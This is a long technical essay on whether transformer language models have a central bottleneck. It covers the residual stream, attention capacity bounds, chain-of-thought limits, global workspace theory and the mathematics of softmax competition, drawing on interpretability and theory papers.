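# Whether transformers have a central bottleneck: the residual stream, softmax competition and the interpretability evidence

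## How information moves in a transformer, and what a central bottleneck would be

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually of text, and predicts what comes next. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use a version of it. It consists of a stack of similar layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each of which processes every position in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study how these networks work internally, and consciousness scientists have both asked whether the information that decides the output passes through a central place, and whether pieces of information compete to get there. They have reached opposite answers, partly because they use "bottleneck" to mean different things.

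### One token's path through the network

Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each position in the text then has its own vector, and the layers gradually add information to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream.

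A layer changes the residual stream only by adding to it. If h(l) is the vector at one position as it enters layer l, then

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

The attention term brings in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small conventional network that works on one position at a time, and in most models its input already includes what attention has just added. Because nothing overwrites the old contents, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers so far have written. Elhage and colleagues draw two consequences. Information stays in the stream until some later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and a layer near the top can use what a layer near the bottom wrote even if the layers in between ignore it. (Their account sets aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that comes before each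 reading.)

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains that information gets from one position to another only through attention, and only when a "key" at the source matches a "query" at the destination. Attention heads do this, and each layer has many of them. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a learned matrix to get the query. It multiplies the stream at every position up to and including the current one by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key is that position's score. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the total of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's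 residual stream.

In the example, a head at "is" might form a query that matches the key at "France", and so copy information about the country to the position where the model needs it. The designer supplies the matrices, and training determines what the queries and keys respond to. The query and key determine where a head copies from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies, so two heads can attend to the same word and copy different facts about it. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together. Each head sets its weights independently, so one can give "France" almost no weight while another gives it nearly all of its weight.

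Models of this type are "decoder-only", meaning that a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The keys and values of earlier positions therefore never change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache holds separate entries for every earlier position at every layer, so a new token can use these entries and needs no summary of the past. But a head in layer 5 can look up only layer-5 keys and values, which reflect what the stream contained at that depth. Something the model works out in layer 30 can reach layer 31 and above at later positions, but it can reach the lower layers only if it appears in the text the model writes.

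After the last layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by a fixed unembedding matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model then samples one token, such as "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next position.

### Terms for what the vectors hold

Researchers look for directions in a residual stream vector because the vector is unreadable as a list of numbers. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept or property. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) lists examples ranging from the number of characters in a line of text to the Golden Gate Bridge and the awareness of being in an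 evaluation. A model can store more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time.

Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it, so researchers test this by intervening. In ablation, they remove a component or a direction, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, and see how the model's behaviour changes. In patching, they replace an activation with the corresponding one from another run. For example, they could run the model on "The capital of Italy is", save the vector at "Italy" after some layer, insert it at "France" after the same layer in a run on "The capital of France is", and check whether the answer changes to "Rome". If it does, the vector carried the information that determined the answer at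 that layer.

### Attention began as a way around a bottleneck

Attention is older than the transformer, and was invented to address a suspected bottleneck. In the neural translation systems of the early 2010s, an encoder read the source sentence one word at a time, updating an internal state, and then produced a single vector from which a decoder wrote the translation. This vector had the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that it limited the systems' performance.

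Their alternative kept one vector for each source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scored every source vector against its own current state, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted sum of the vectors. The context for output word i is c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, where h_j is the vector for source word j and α_ij is its softmax weight. This gave the decoder a new summary for each word it wrote, drawn mainly from the parts of the sentence relevant to that word.

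The three researchers trained both designs on the same English–French data and tested them on 3,003 unseen sentences, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the fixed-vector model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75. When trained on sentences of up to 30 words, they scored 13.93 and 21.50, so the attention model trained on short sentences scored higher than the fixed-vector model trained on longer ones. The fixed-vector model's scores fell steeply as test sentences grew longer, while the attention model trained on the longer sentences showed no decline even at 50 words or more. Some of the overall gap may be due to the attention model's encoder also reading the sentence in both directions, but the pattern across lengths is what one would expect if a single vector could not hold enough information about long sentences.

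The 2017 transformer kept attention and dropped the internal state that was updated word by word. Its design therefore descends from an effort to remove a bottleneck, but that history doesn't settle whether the transformer has one. The 2014 attention mechanism ended the reliance on a single summary of the sentence, but it used a softmax, which divides a fixed total of weight among the source words. This looks like competition, because one word can gain weight only if others lose it.

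### Three senses of "bottleneck"

In the most literal sense, a bottleneck is a limit on how much information a channel can carry. A postcard, for example, has room for about a hundred words, so a longer message has to be cut to fit. But the sender could also post ten postcards, or telephone instead.

A bottleneck can also be a single route that all information must take to affect the output. The only bridge to an island is a single route for cars, however many lanes it has. With ten lanes and light traffic, cars don't compete for space, but closing the bridge would still stop them all from reaching the island.

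The third sense is a limited workspace, which is a small store that contents must compete to enter and that many processes read from. The front page of a small-town newspaper is an example. Editors choose a few stories from many, and the mayor, the shopkeepers and the school all act on what they read there. Plenty of news still travels by word of mouth, so the front page is not the only route. Any limited workspace has a capacity limit, but that doesn't imply anything about how much other channels can carry.

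The fixed-length vector of 2014 was both a capacity limit and a single route. It was not a limited workspace, since only one decoder read it and the encoder had to compress the whole sentence into it rather than admit some contents and exclude others. In a transformer, the capacity limit and the single route are again distinct. Elhage and colleagues call residual stream vectors "bottleneck activations" because of their limited capacity. Every layer must communicate through the stream, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The last position's vector at the top of the stack is a single route for the next token, because the unembedding has no other input. Neither fact shows that the model has a limited workspace. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because evidence for one sense of "bottleneck" is regularly quoted as if it supported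 another.

### The workspace and its rival picture

The idea of a limited workspace comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 as an account of consciousness. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Contents compete to enter a limited store, and a content becomes conscious when it enters and the store makes it available to all the processors. Broadcast means making one content available to many later computations at once. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version of the theory.

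Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited, state the theory as four conditions:

- Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that do substantial work in parallel.
- Limited workspace: these subsystems connect to a store of limited capacity, so that some selective mechanism has to determine what enters. (Butlin and his co-authors call this condition "bottleneck".)
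- Broadcast: what is in the store goes to all the modules.
- State-dependent selection: what the store holds now affects what enters next, which allows it to direct the modules through a task with several steps.

Transformers meet some of these conditions more clearly than others. They have a kind of selection, since each head computes its query from the current residual stream, so what it retrieves depends on what is already there. It is less clear that they have modules. A transformer has many heads and neurons, but nobody has to build in a vision module or a language module, and whether training produces anything like them is an empirical question. For broadcast, what layer 20 writes is available to every layer above it and, through attention, to later positions, but within one pass it cannot reach the layers below. If "all modules" includes those lower layers, the architecture cannot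 meet the broadcast condition. If it means everything downstream, the condition may hold, depending on how many later components actually use what was written.

In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001) accepts much of the workspace account but warns against treating the workspace as a place. On his view, contents become conscious by gaining influence, or "clout" as he prefers to call it, in the brain. They can do this where they are, without moving or changing into a special format, much as a person can become famous without moving house. No central authority grants this influence, and the winning contents do not appear on an inner screen. A few contents get enough support from specialised processes to persist and shape what the organism does, while the rest have modest local effects and fade. The winners also change the conditions under which later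 contents compete, so something like an executive emerges. Dennett compares it to a political coalition and explicitly does not locate it at any site.

Dennett argues that fame consists entirely of its aftermath. He imagines a first-time novelist who has a magazine cover and a television appearance arranged when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up the world's attention for a month. The novelist has everything that normally leads to fame but is not famous. By the same reasoning, a strong signal in part of a network has influence only if it affects what happens next, so one has to check its effects as well as its strength.

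The two pictures are closer than they first look. In their contribution to the commentaries, Dehaene and Naccache treat Dennett's clout as another name for broadcast. Both sides expect a few contents to win and many to lose, but they differ on whether contents win in a shared store with limited room or wherever they happen to be. So failing to find a central store in a transformer would not rule out competition.

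Comparisons based on the architecture alone can support either picture. *The Ignition Index* (2026) likens the residual stream to the workspace's shared channel and attention heads to its routing system. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the same components to Dennett's earlier "multiple drafts" model, with each head writing a draft of the next token and the MLP editing it. Both are reasonable comparisons, but neither is evidence, because the architecture doesn't determine how unequal the influence of different contents becomes in a trained model.

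### Three tests for competition

Influence can be unequal without being competitive. A loud instrument in an orchestra contributes more than a quiet one, but both remain in the sound. Three measurable conditions should hold before we call the influence of contents in a transformer competitive in the sense that workspace theory and Dennett intend.

One sign of a central bottleneck is rivalry, meaning that strengthening one content weakens another. Researchers can test for it by strengthening content A, through patching or a changed prompt, and measuring whether content B then has less effect on later processing. Softmax weights within a single head always compete because they sum to one, so they are poor evidence of a bottleneck. B may lose weight in one head and still reach the same destination through another. To test the whole model, Dehaene and Naccache propose asking it to hold two concepts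 in mind at once and looking for interference, because in humans attending to one task can delay awareness of a second stimulus by hundreds of milliseconds.

Another feature of a central bottleneck would be a nearly all-or-none outcome. In the brain, workspace theorists report ignition, a sudden switch from weak, local activity to a strong and widely available representation, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus. A stimulus just below the threshold produces a limited wave of activity that dies away. A stimulus exactly at the threshold can produce either result, so responses across trials form two clusters with little in between. To test a model for the same pattern, researchers can increase the strength of the evidence in small steps and check whether the internal representation strengthens smoothly or jumps. Softmax alone does not guarantee a jump. Bahdanau and colleagues saw its graded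 weighting as an advantage. To translate "the man" into "l'homme", their model had to use both English words, because the form of the French article depends on the noun. Choosing only one source word would have lost that information.

*The Ignition Index* varies signal strength by corrupting tokens and adding noise, trains a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations) at every layer, and fits an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy across layers. A steep curve means that the property becomes readable abruptly with depth. Neuroscientists use "ignition" to mean a threshold in signal strength, and a steep curve doesn't establish one, because the representation at any given layer could still grow smoothly as the signal gets stronger.

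The remaining requirement is wide reach, meaning that the winner affects many later computations. Ablating the winner or swapping it for another content should change the results of several different tasks, or the activity of many downstream components, and should do so more than the same intervention on other directions of similar size. The comparison is needed because any large enough disturbance of the residual stream will change many things. This requirement is central to the argument over the J-space, a set of representations that Gurnee and colleagues identified by their average effect on what a model is disposed to say.

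The residual stream clearly fails to act as a bottleneck when two heads write different information into separate directions of it. Both contributions remain there in full, apart from the rescaling, so they don't compete. Sampling a token clearly meets all three requirements, because one token's probability can rise only if the others' fall, exactly one token enters the text, and every later position can attend to it. Transformers therefore certainly contain one competitive selection with wide effects, at the end of each pass. Whether anything similar happens earlier, in the layers between the embedding and the output, is an open question.

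## Capacity: what the architecture alone implies

A model's published dimensions are enough to answer some questions about bottlenecks without any experiment. They determine how many numbers can pass from one layer to the next, from earlier positions to later ones, and from the model's output back to its input. These are upper limits, and a trained model may use only a small part of this capacity.

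### One model in numbers

The published configuration of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a common format, the vector at one position can hold at most 81,920 bits, or about 10 kilobytes.

The key-value cache takes a little more work. Only every fourth layer, 16 in all, uses standard attention. The other 48 use linear attention, which folds the past into a running state of fixed size instead of keeping an entry for each token. In the 16 standard layers, 24 heads form their own queries but share four sets of keys and values, and each key or value has 256 numbers. One token therefore adds 16 × 4 × 2 × 256 = 32,768 numbers to the cache, more than six times as many as its residual stream vector has. At the model's native context length of 262,144 tokens, the cache holds about 8.6 billion numbers,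 or 17 gigabytes. (The running states add about 38 million numbers, however long the text is.)

A sampled token carries far less information than a residual stream vector can hold. The vocabulary has 248,320 entries, so a token conveys at most log2(248,320), or about 17.9 bits, and usually much less because text is predictable. Even at that maximum, matching the capacity of one vector would take nearly 4,600 tokens.

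| Part of Qwen3.6-27B | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled token | 1 | 17.9 |
| Residual stream, one position | 5,120 | 81,920 |
| Output of one layer's heads, one position | 6,144 | 98,304 |
| Key-value cache, one token | 32,768 | 524,288 |
| Residual stream, 262,144 positions | 1.3 billion | 21 billion |
| Key-value cache, 262,144 tokens | 8.6 billion | 137 billion |

### Wide cuts and narrow cuts

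A cut divides the computation into an earlier and a later part, and its width is the number of bits that can cross it. A cut between two layers is very wide when the text is long, because every position has its own vector. It is equally wide at every depth, because the residual stream has the same dimension throughout. A cut between the past text and the current token is wider still, because the cache keeps entries from 16 layers rather than one.

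Information flow is narrowest at the end of the forward pass. The 5,120 numbers at the last position must contain everything that affects the next token. A full context can contain 57 times as many bits as that vector can hold, so the model has to select or compress information from long inputs. Anything the upper layers pass back to the lower ones must then fit into the 17.9 bits of the sampled token.

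The model computes the cache from the text, so the cache cannot contain more information than the text does, which is at most 4.7 million bits for a full context. The cache has room for about 29,000 times as much. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a stricter limit for an idealised class of transformers. Suppose Alice sees the first half of a text and Bob the second, with N tokens in each half. Under two technical conditions, Alice can send Bob only a constant times log N bits and he can still compute every activation in his half, even though his positions can attend to any of hers. This is possible because the queries and keys fall into a fixed number of groups, however long the text is. As a result, these idealised models cannot do some tasks, such as checking whether two long halves are identical. So a cut can have a large raw capacity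 while very little useful information crosses it.

### A crowded stream

The residual stream is equally wide at every layer, but it could still be too narrow at all of them. Elhage and colleagues argue that demand for its dimensions should be very high. They calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, as do the layers above. All the neurons below have to pass information to those above through the same vector.

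The ratio is similar in Qwen3.6-27B. Each layer has 17,408 MLP neurons and 6,144 attention-head output values. By the middle of the stack, the layers have written about 754,000 of these outputs into the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions, or about 147 per dimension.

Elhage and colleagues also found hints that models free up space in the residual stream by deleting information. Some MLP neurons have output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction from their input weights, so they read a direction and write its negative. Some attention heads that attend mainly to the current token do something similar. This may be a kind of memory management, but the researchers note that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, as part of some other computation.

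The ratio of outputs to dimensions probably overstates the crowding. Many neurons can contribute to a single feature, and many contribute little on a given token. A head in the models Elhage and colleagues describe often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of the stream. The token embeddings and the directions the unembedding reads also take up relatively few dimensions, leaving most free for the layers in between.

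Scarcity of this kind forces components to share capacity, but it doesn't force contents to exclude one another. Superposition lets them overlap, and interference can grow gradually without any one content displacing the others. Erasing one content to make room for another would be competition, but erasing a content because no later layer needed it would not. We can't tell from the weights alone which of these happens.

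### Attention heads as channels of fixed width

Other results concern how much information one layer can bring to one position. They use communication complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. Each person can compute as much as they like, and only the messages are limited. This suits a transformer, where each position can do a lot of work on its own vector but learns about other positions only through attention.

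*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) applied it to function composition. In the paper's example, a prompt lists people's mothers ("the mother of John is Helen"), then professions ("Helen is a doctor"), and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to compute f(g(x)), where g maps a person to their mother, f maps a person to their profession, and x is John.

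They proved that a single attention layer cannot answer all such questions reliably if

H(d + 1)p < n log2 n

where H is the number of heads, d is the number of values each head outputs, p is the number of bits per value, and n is the number of entries in each list.

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has to produce the answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. But Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so her message has to distinguish all n^n ways of assigning n professions to n people, which takes n log2 n bits.

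An attention layer lets Faye communicate less than that. A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by the sum of the weights. Faye's tokens contribute d numbers to the numerator and one to the denominator. Xavier can compute the head's output from these and the corresponding numbers from Grace's tokens and his own. Across all heads, Faye's tokens influence the answer through only H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log2 n, at least two different lists of professions produce the same message, and some question has different answers for those lists.

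For a standard attention layer in Qwen3.6-27B, the left side is 24 × 257 × 16 = 98,688 bits, so the theorem applies once the lists have more than about 7,650 entries. With 10,000 entries, a single layer must get at least 8.6% of randomly chosen questions wrong. Real layers probably fail sooner, because the proof lets Faye use any code, whereas an attention head can send only a weighted sum, which Peng and colleagues point out is a poor way to encode a long list.

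A second layer removes this obstacle. The first layer can bring "Helen" to the position of the question, and the second can use it to form a query and look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for several layers, so we can infer little from it about how a 64-layer model handles the same question.

In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) had earlier studied how many positions a head can gather information from at once. In their sparse averaging task, each position has a vector and a list of q other positions, and must output the average of the vectors at those positions. One attention head can do this approximately if its queries and keys have enough dimensions. The number required grows roughly in proportion to q but only logarithmically with input length, whereas a recurrent network needs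 a state that grows in proportion to input length.

The proof that a narrower head fails uses two people, Alice and Bob, who each have a string of q bits and want to know whether there is any place where both have a 1. Classical results show that this can take q bits of communication. Alice turns her string into a list of positions, choosing one of two positions for each bit. Bob puts vectors at both positions for each bit so that the average over Alice's list is −1 exactly when the two strings have no 1 in the same place. If a head could compute this average, Alice would need to send only her query, which has m numbers of p bits each, so mp must be at least proportional to q.

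Sanford and colleagues also found a sharp difference between pairs and triples. Given a sequence of N integers, a single head with three-dimensional queries and keys can determine for each integer whether it and another one sum to zero modulo a fixed number. To determine whether it and two others do, one layer needs a total width mpH that grows almost in proportion to N. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that adding layers doesn't remove the difficulty. They also doubt that it matters much for language, where a subject, verb and object are usually near each other and a model can link two of them before adding the third.

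These bounds all limit capacity, but none of the channels is central. In Qwen3.6-27B, the heads at one position output up to 6,144 numbers in each of 64 layers, or about 393,000 over a whole pass. The bounds limit how much arrives in one step, and information that doesn't fit through one head can go through another or arrive at a later layer.

### When different texts end in the same vector

The last position is more constrained, because the prediction of the next token depends on its final vector alone. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that two different texts can produce almost the same vector there. They compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more. If the effect of position fades with distance, the two final vectors get arbitrarily close as the text grows, and at some length they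 round to the same values in the computer's number format.

Softmax explains most of this. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens of instructions followed by 100 ones, and a head gives them all equal weight. The ones then receive 90.91% of the attention, or 90.99% if there are 101 of them. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, rounds both shares to the same number.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. When they asked it to count the ones in a string, the vectors for strings whose lengths differed by one digit were nearly indistinguishable at a length of about 50. Varying the digits delayed the collapse. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

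They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. When asked for the last element of a string of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the string reached about 300 elements. It did much better when the zero came first. They argue that information from the first token can reach the last position by many paths, through any of the positions in between, while information from the last token can travel only through its own column of layers. They derive a bound on this effect by counting paths weighted by attention, but they assume that the attention weights are independent of the input. In practice, models often learn to favour recent tokens, so position alone doesn't determine which information is lost.

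These failures occur at a single route, where attention averages over many similar tokens and the difference between strings is lost before it reaches the vector. The vector's capacity is not the cause, since distinguishing a string that ends in zero from one that ends in one takes only one bit, and a vector the size of Qwen3.6-27B's has room for 81,920 bits. A hint to check carefully improved Gemini's answers considerably, which also suggests that the information was still available at earlier positions and that the model could attend to it differently.

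### Long chains of reasoning have to pass through text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Attention heads can look up only entries from their own layer, so each step that depends on an earlier result must happen in a higher layer, even if it happens at a later position. A long enough chain of such steps uses up the layers, and the model must then emit a token to continue.

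If each attention block and each MLP performs one step, a 64-layer transformer can perform at most 128 dependent steps in a pass, so a chain of 1,000 needs at least eight passes, with seven tokens between them. This limit applies only to steps that have to be serial. A model could add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds, for example, by repeatedly adding them in pairs. Linear-attention layers are a partial exception because their running state passes from token to token within one layer. Experimental models that feed internal vectors back to the lower layers are another.

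A thousand tokens of written reasoning carry at most 17,900 bits back to the bottom of the network, less than a quarter of what one residual stream vector can hold. The cache preserves the rest of what the model computed, but only the upper layers can read it.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof of such a limit for models with several layers that does not depend on unproven conjectures. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence, where each function needs the previous one's result. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use. The positions that describe a later step therefore come before those that describe an earlier one, and so cannot attend to them and prepare the answer in advance. The theorem is that a decoder with L layers fails whenever

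Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt. One more layer is enough for a small model to solve the task, and so is a single layer that may write down one intermediate result per step.

The exponent shrinks so fast that the bound does not directly apply to real models. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the bound begins to apply at a prompt length of about 10^(10^34) tokens. He therefore measured how accuracy depends on the number of steps at ordinary prompt lengths.

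He gave three models maths problems under two conditions. In one, they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. In the other, they had to answer directly, with a limit of 32 tokens for the school-level problems of the GSM8K benchmark. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, has 64 layers. These are its scores on GSM8K, where the number of steps is the number of calculator operations in the reference solution:

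| Steps | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Only 14 problems had seven or more steps, but the harder MATH benchmark showed the same pattern. As the number of equations rose, accuracy without written reasoning fell from 45.5% to 15.4%, while accuracy with it stayed between 82% and 89%. On MMLU and ARC, two benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, writing out the reasoning added less than five points.

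Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gap, which stayed about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems. Writing more tokens also gives the model more computation, a confound that is harder to rule out because his design cannot separate it from the benefit of storing intermediate results. The models had also learned to write out their reasoning, so answering directly may have been unfamiliar. But he cites an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, and it solved 5.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 20.6% with written steps.

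The accuracy of direct answers drops long before the model runs out of layers. One reason may be that a single arithmetic operation takes several layers. Another is that the layers that perform a step may come before the layer where the previous result becomes available. Training may also not teach models to chain steps internally. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that this ability develops slowly. It trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and gave them a puzzle of seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. The model had to follow one link and then retrieve a year. Transformers answered about 50% correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

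The prompt there contained every fact and the cache kept every token, so memory was not the problem. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that models sometimes answer two-step questions without writing anything down, and that this may improve with scale. Some of that success, though probably not all, comes from having seen the answer in training. The models in Kurtulush's experiment date from 2024, so its exact numbers may not hold for current models. The architectural limit applies to standard transformers of any size, but the models in these experiments fell far short of it.

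### A wide stream can still contain a small workspace

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) considers whether the residual stream could be a global workspace. In the argument that it could, attention heads are the modules and the stream is the limited-capacity store, because it has fewer dimensions than the attention and MLP layers that write to it. Broadcast and state-dependent selection then arguably follow from how later layers read the stream.

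"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (Butlin et al., 2023) questions whether the residual stream's width makes it a bottleneck, because the system's input is equally wide. It regards the lack of recurrence as a more fundamental problem, because the components that write to the stream get nothing back from it. If each module belongs to one layer, the stream cannot broadcast to all modules, and if a module extends over several layers, it can no longer be separated from the stream. The paper concludes that there is only a "relatively weak case" that transformer language models have any of the four workspace properties.

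The objection about width is hard to reconcile with Butlin and colleagues' own definition, which requires the workspace to have less capacity than all the modules that feed it combined, but not to be narrower than the input. In each layer of Qwen3.6-27B, 23,552 neuron and head outputs feed a stream of 5,120 dimensions, so by a simple count the model meets that requirement. However, Butlin and colleagues also require a mechanism that selects what enters, and the count shows only that the outputs have to share space.

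Their objection about recurrence is stronger, since it holds for any single pass. Over several passes, every layer can respond to the sampled tokens, but these carry far less information than the stream. Whether this loop is enough depends on whether the theory requires a workspace to reach all modules within one pass, which can't be settled by calculation.

Neither objection rules out a limited workspace in a transformer that has no narrow layer. A model could reserve 100 of its 5,120 dimensions for contents that most later components read. Earlier layers would admit only a few contents to these dimensions at a time, and the other 5,020 would carry information that only a few components use. Every layer would be equally wide, but the model would still have a store that contents compete to enter and many components read from.

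Such a store could be very small. Naming twenty concepts from a list as long as Qwen3.6-27B's vocabulary takes at most 358 bits, less than half a percent of what the vector at one position can hold, so measuring the width of the layers would not reveal the store. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) accordingly treats the workspace experiments by Gurnee and colleagues as a partial answer to the worry that transformers lack competition for limited capacity, even though the models' layers are no narrower than before.

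A bottleneck does not imply selection either. Early neural translation models passed everything through a fixed-length vector, but the encoder compressed the whole sentence instead of choosing among its contents. To find out whether a model selects, researchers have to examine what its trained weights do when two contents are present at once.

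## Softmax as competition: what the mathematics supports

Within one attention head, tokens compete for a fixed total weight. *DnA* (2026), which proposes a modified attention mechanism for image models, calls this total an "attention budget". The conclusion that pieces of information compete for influence over the whole model requires further assumptions, several of which do not hold.

### One head's weights

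If a head gives n tokens the scores s_1 to s_n, the softmax weight of token i is

a_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

Raising one score, s_j, makes the denominator larger. For every other token the numerator stays the same, so its weight falls, at the rate a_i × a_j. For token j the numerator grows as well, and its weight rises at the rate a_j(1 − a_j). A single formula covers both cases:

da_i/ds_j = a_i(1[i=j] − a_j)

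Here 1[i=j] equals 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. All weights are positive, so raising token j's score lowers every other token's weight. These decreases add up to the increase in token j's weight.

In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last score to 2 changes them to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first token loses more weight than the second, but both lose about 37% of what they had, so the first weight is still 2.7 times the second. The ratio of two weights is always e^(s_1 − s_2), which doesn't depend on any other score. Raising one token's score therefore takes weight from all the others but doesn't change their order.

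Within one head, then, the weights pass the test of rivalry, because strengthening one weakens the rest, but they don't automatically pass the test of an all-or-none outcome. If the first of two tokens scores g higher than the second, its weight is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is a smooth S-shaped curve. The weight rises gradually from 10% to 90% as g goes from −2.2 to +2.2.

A head can still come close to a switch, depending on how large its trained scores are. If training made all of them ten times larger, the same transition would take place between −0.22 and +0.22 on the old scale. *SSA* (2025) uses the term saturation for the extreme case, where the gap between scores is so wide that nearly all the weight goes to the top token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) points out that the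 sharper the softmax, the more a tiny change in the scores can alter the weights, which makes training less stable.

### Tokens compete, but their contents may not

A head's output is y = Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is what the head would copy from token i if it gave that token all its weight. Combining this with the derivative above shows what a higher score does to the output:

dy/ds_j = a_j(v_j − y)

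As token j takes weight from the others, the output y moves towards v_j. If v_j is already close to y, the output barely changes, however much weight token j takes. For example, if a text mentions France three times and the head would copy much the same vector from each mention, the three tokens compete for weight, but moving weight from one mention to another barely changes the information about France in the output. The weights of repeated contents can also add up. Three tokens with a score of 1 together outweigh one token with a score of 2, because 3 × e^1 is about 8.2 and e^2 is about 7.4.

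The length of v_i matters too. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer from Google, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put remarkably large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although changing these weights did not affect the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at this token were short where the weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. They read the large weight as a way for a head to collect almost nothing. (Later models often use the first token like this, as an attention sink.)

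BERT also discounted common words through the length of their vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length, with rarer words having longer vectors, but only 0.06 with attention weight. Tokens don't compete for vector length, because the head computes v_i from token i's own residual stream, and one vector can be long without making any other shorter. Attention weights alone don't show this kind of selection. A token can also get by far the largest weight but have hardly any effect if its vector is short.

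### Hundreds of separate contests

The weights sum to one only within a single head, at a single position, in a single layer. In Qwen3.6-27B, the example from the previous section, 16 layers use softmax attention with 24 heads each, so the model computes 384 separate sets of weights for every token. It then adds the heads' outputs together without constraining them to a fixed total.

Two heads might both attend to tokens A and B, with the first giving them scores of 3 and 0 and the second giving them 0 and 3. Each token then gets 0.95 of the weight in one head and 0.05 in the other, for a total of 1.00. If A's score in the first head rises to 5, B's weight there drops from 0.05 to 0.01, but B's total falls only to 0.96. Both tokens' contents reach the residual stream almost in full because each token gets most of the weight in one of the heads.

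*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) links the heads through a variant of softmax whose normalisation also takes account of which heads are most confident. In a simplified task where one token in a sequence is relevant, the variant made fewer errors than the usual softmax. On images of digits, ordinary softmax mixed several digits in every head, while the variant produced clearly different patterns in different heads. Standard transformers have no such link. Training could create an indirect one, because heads in later layers form their queries from what earlier heads wrote, but the softmax formula does not make this happen.

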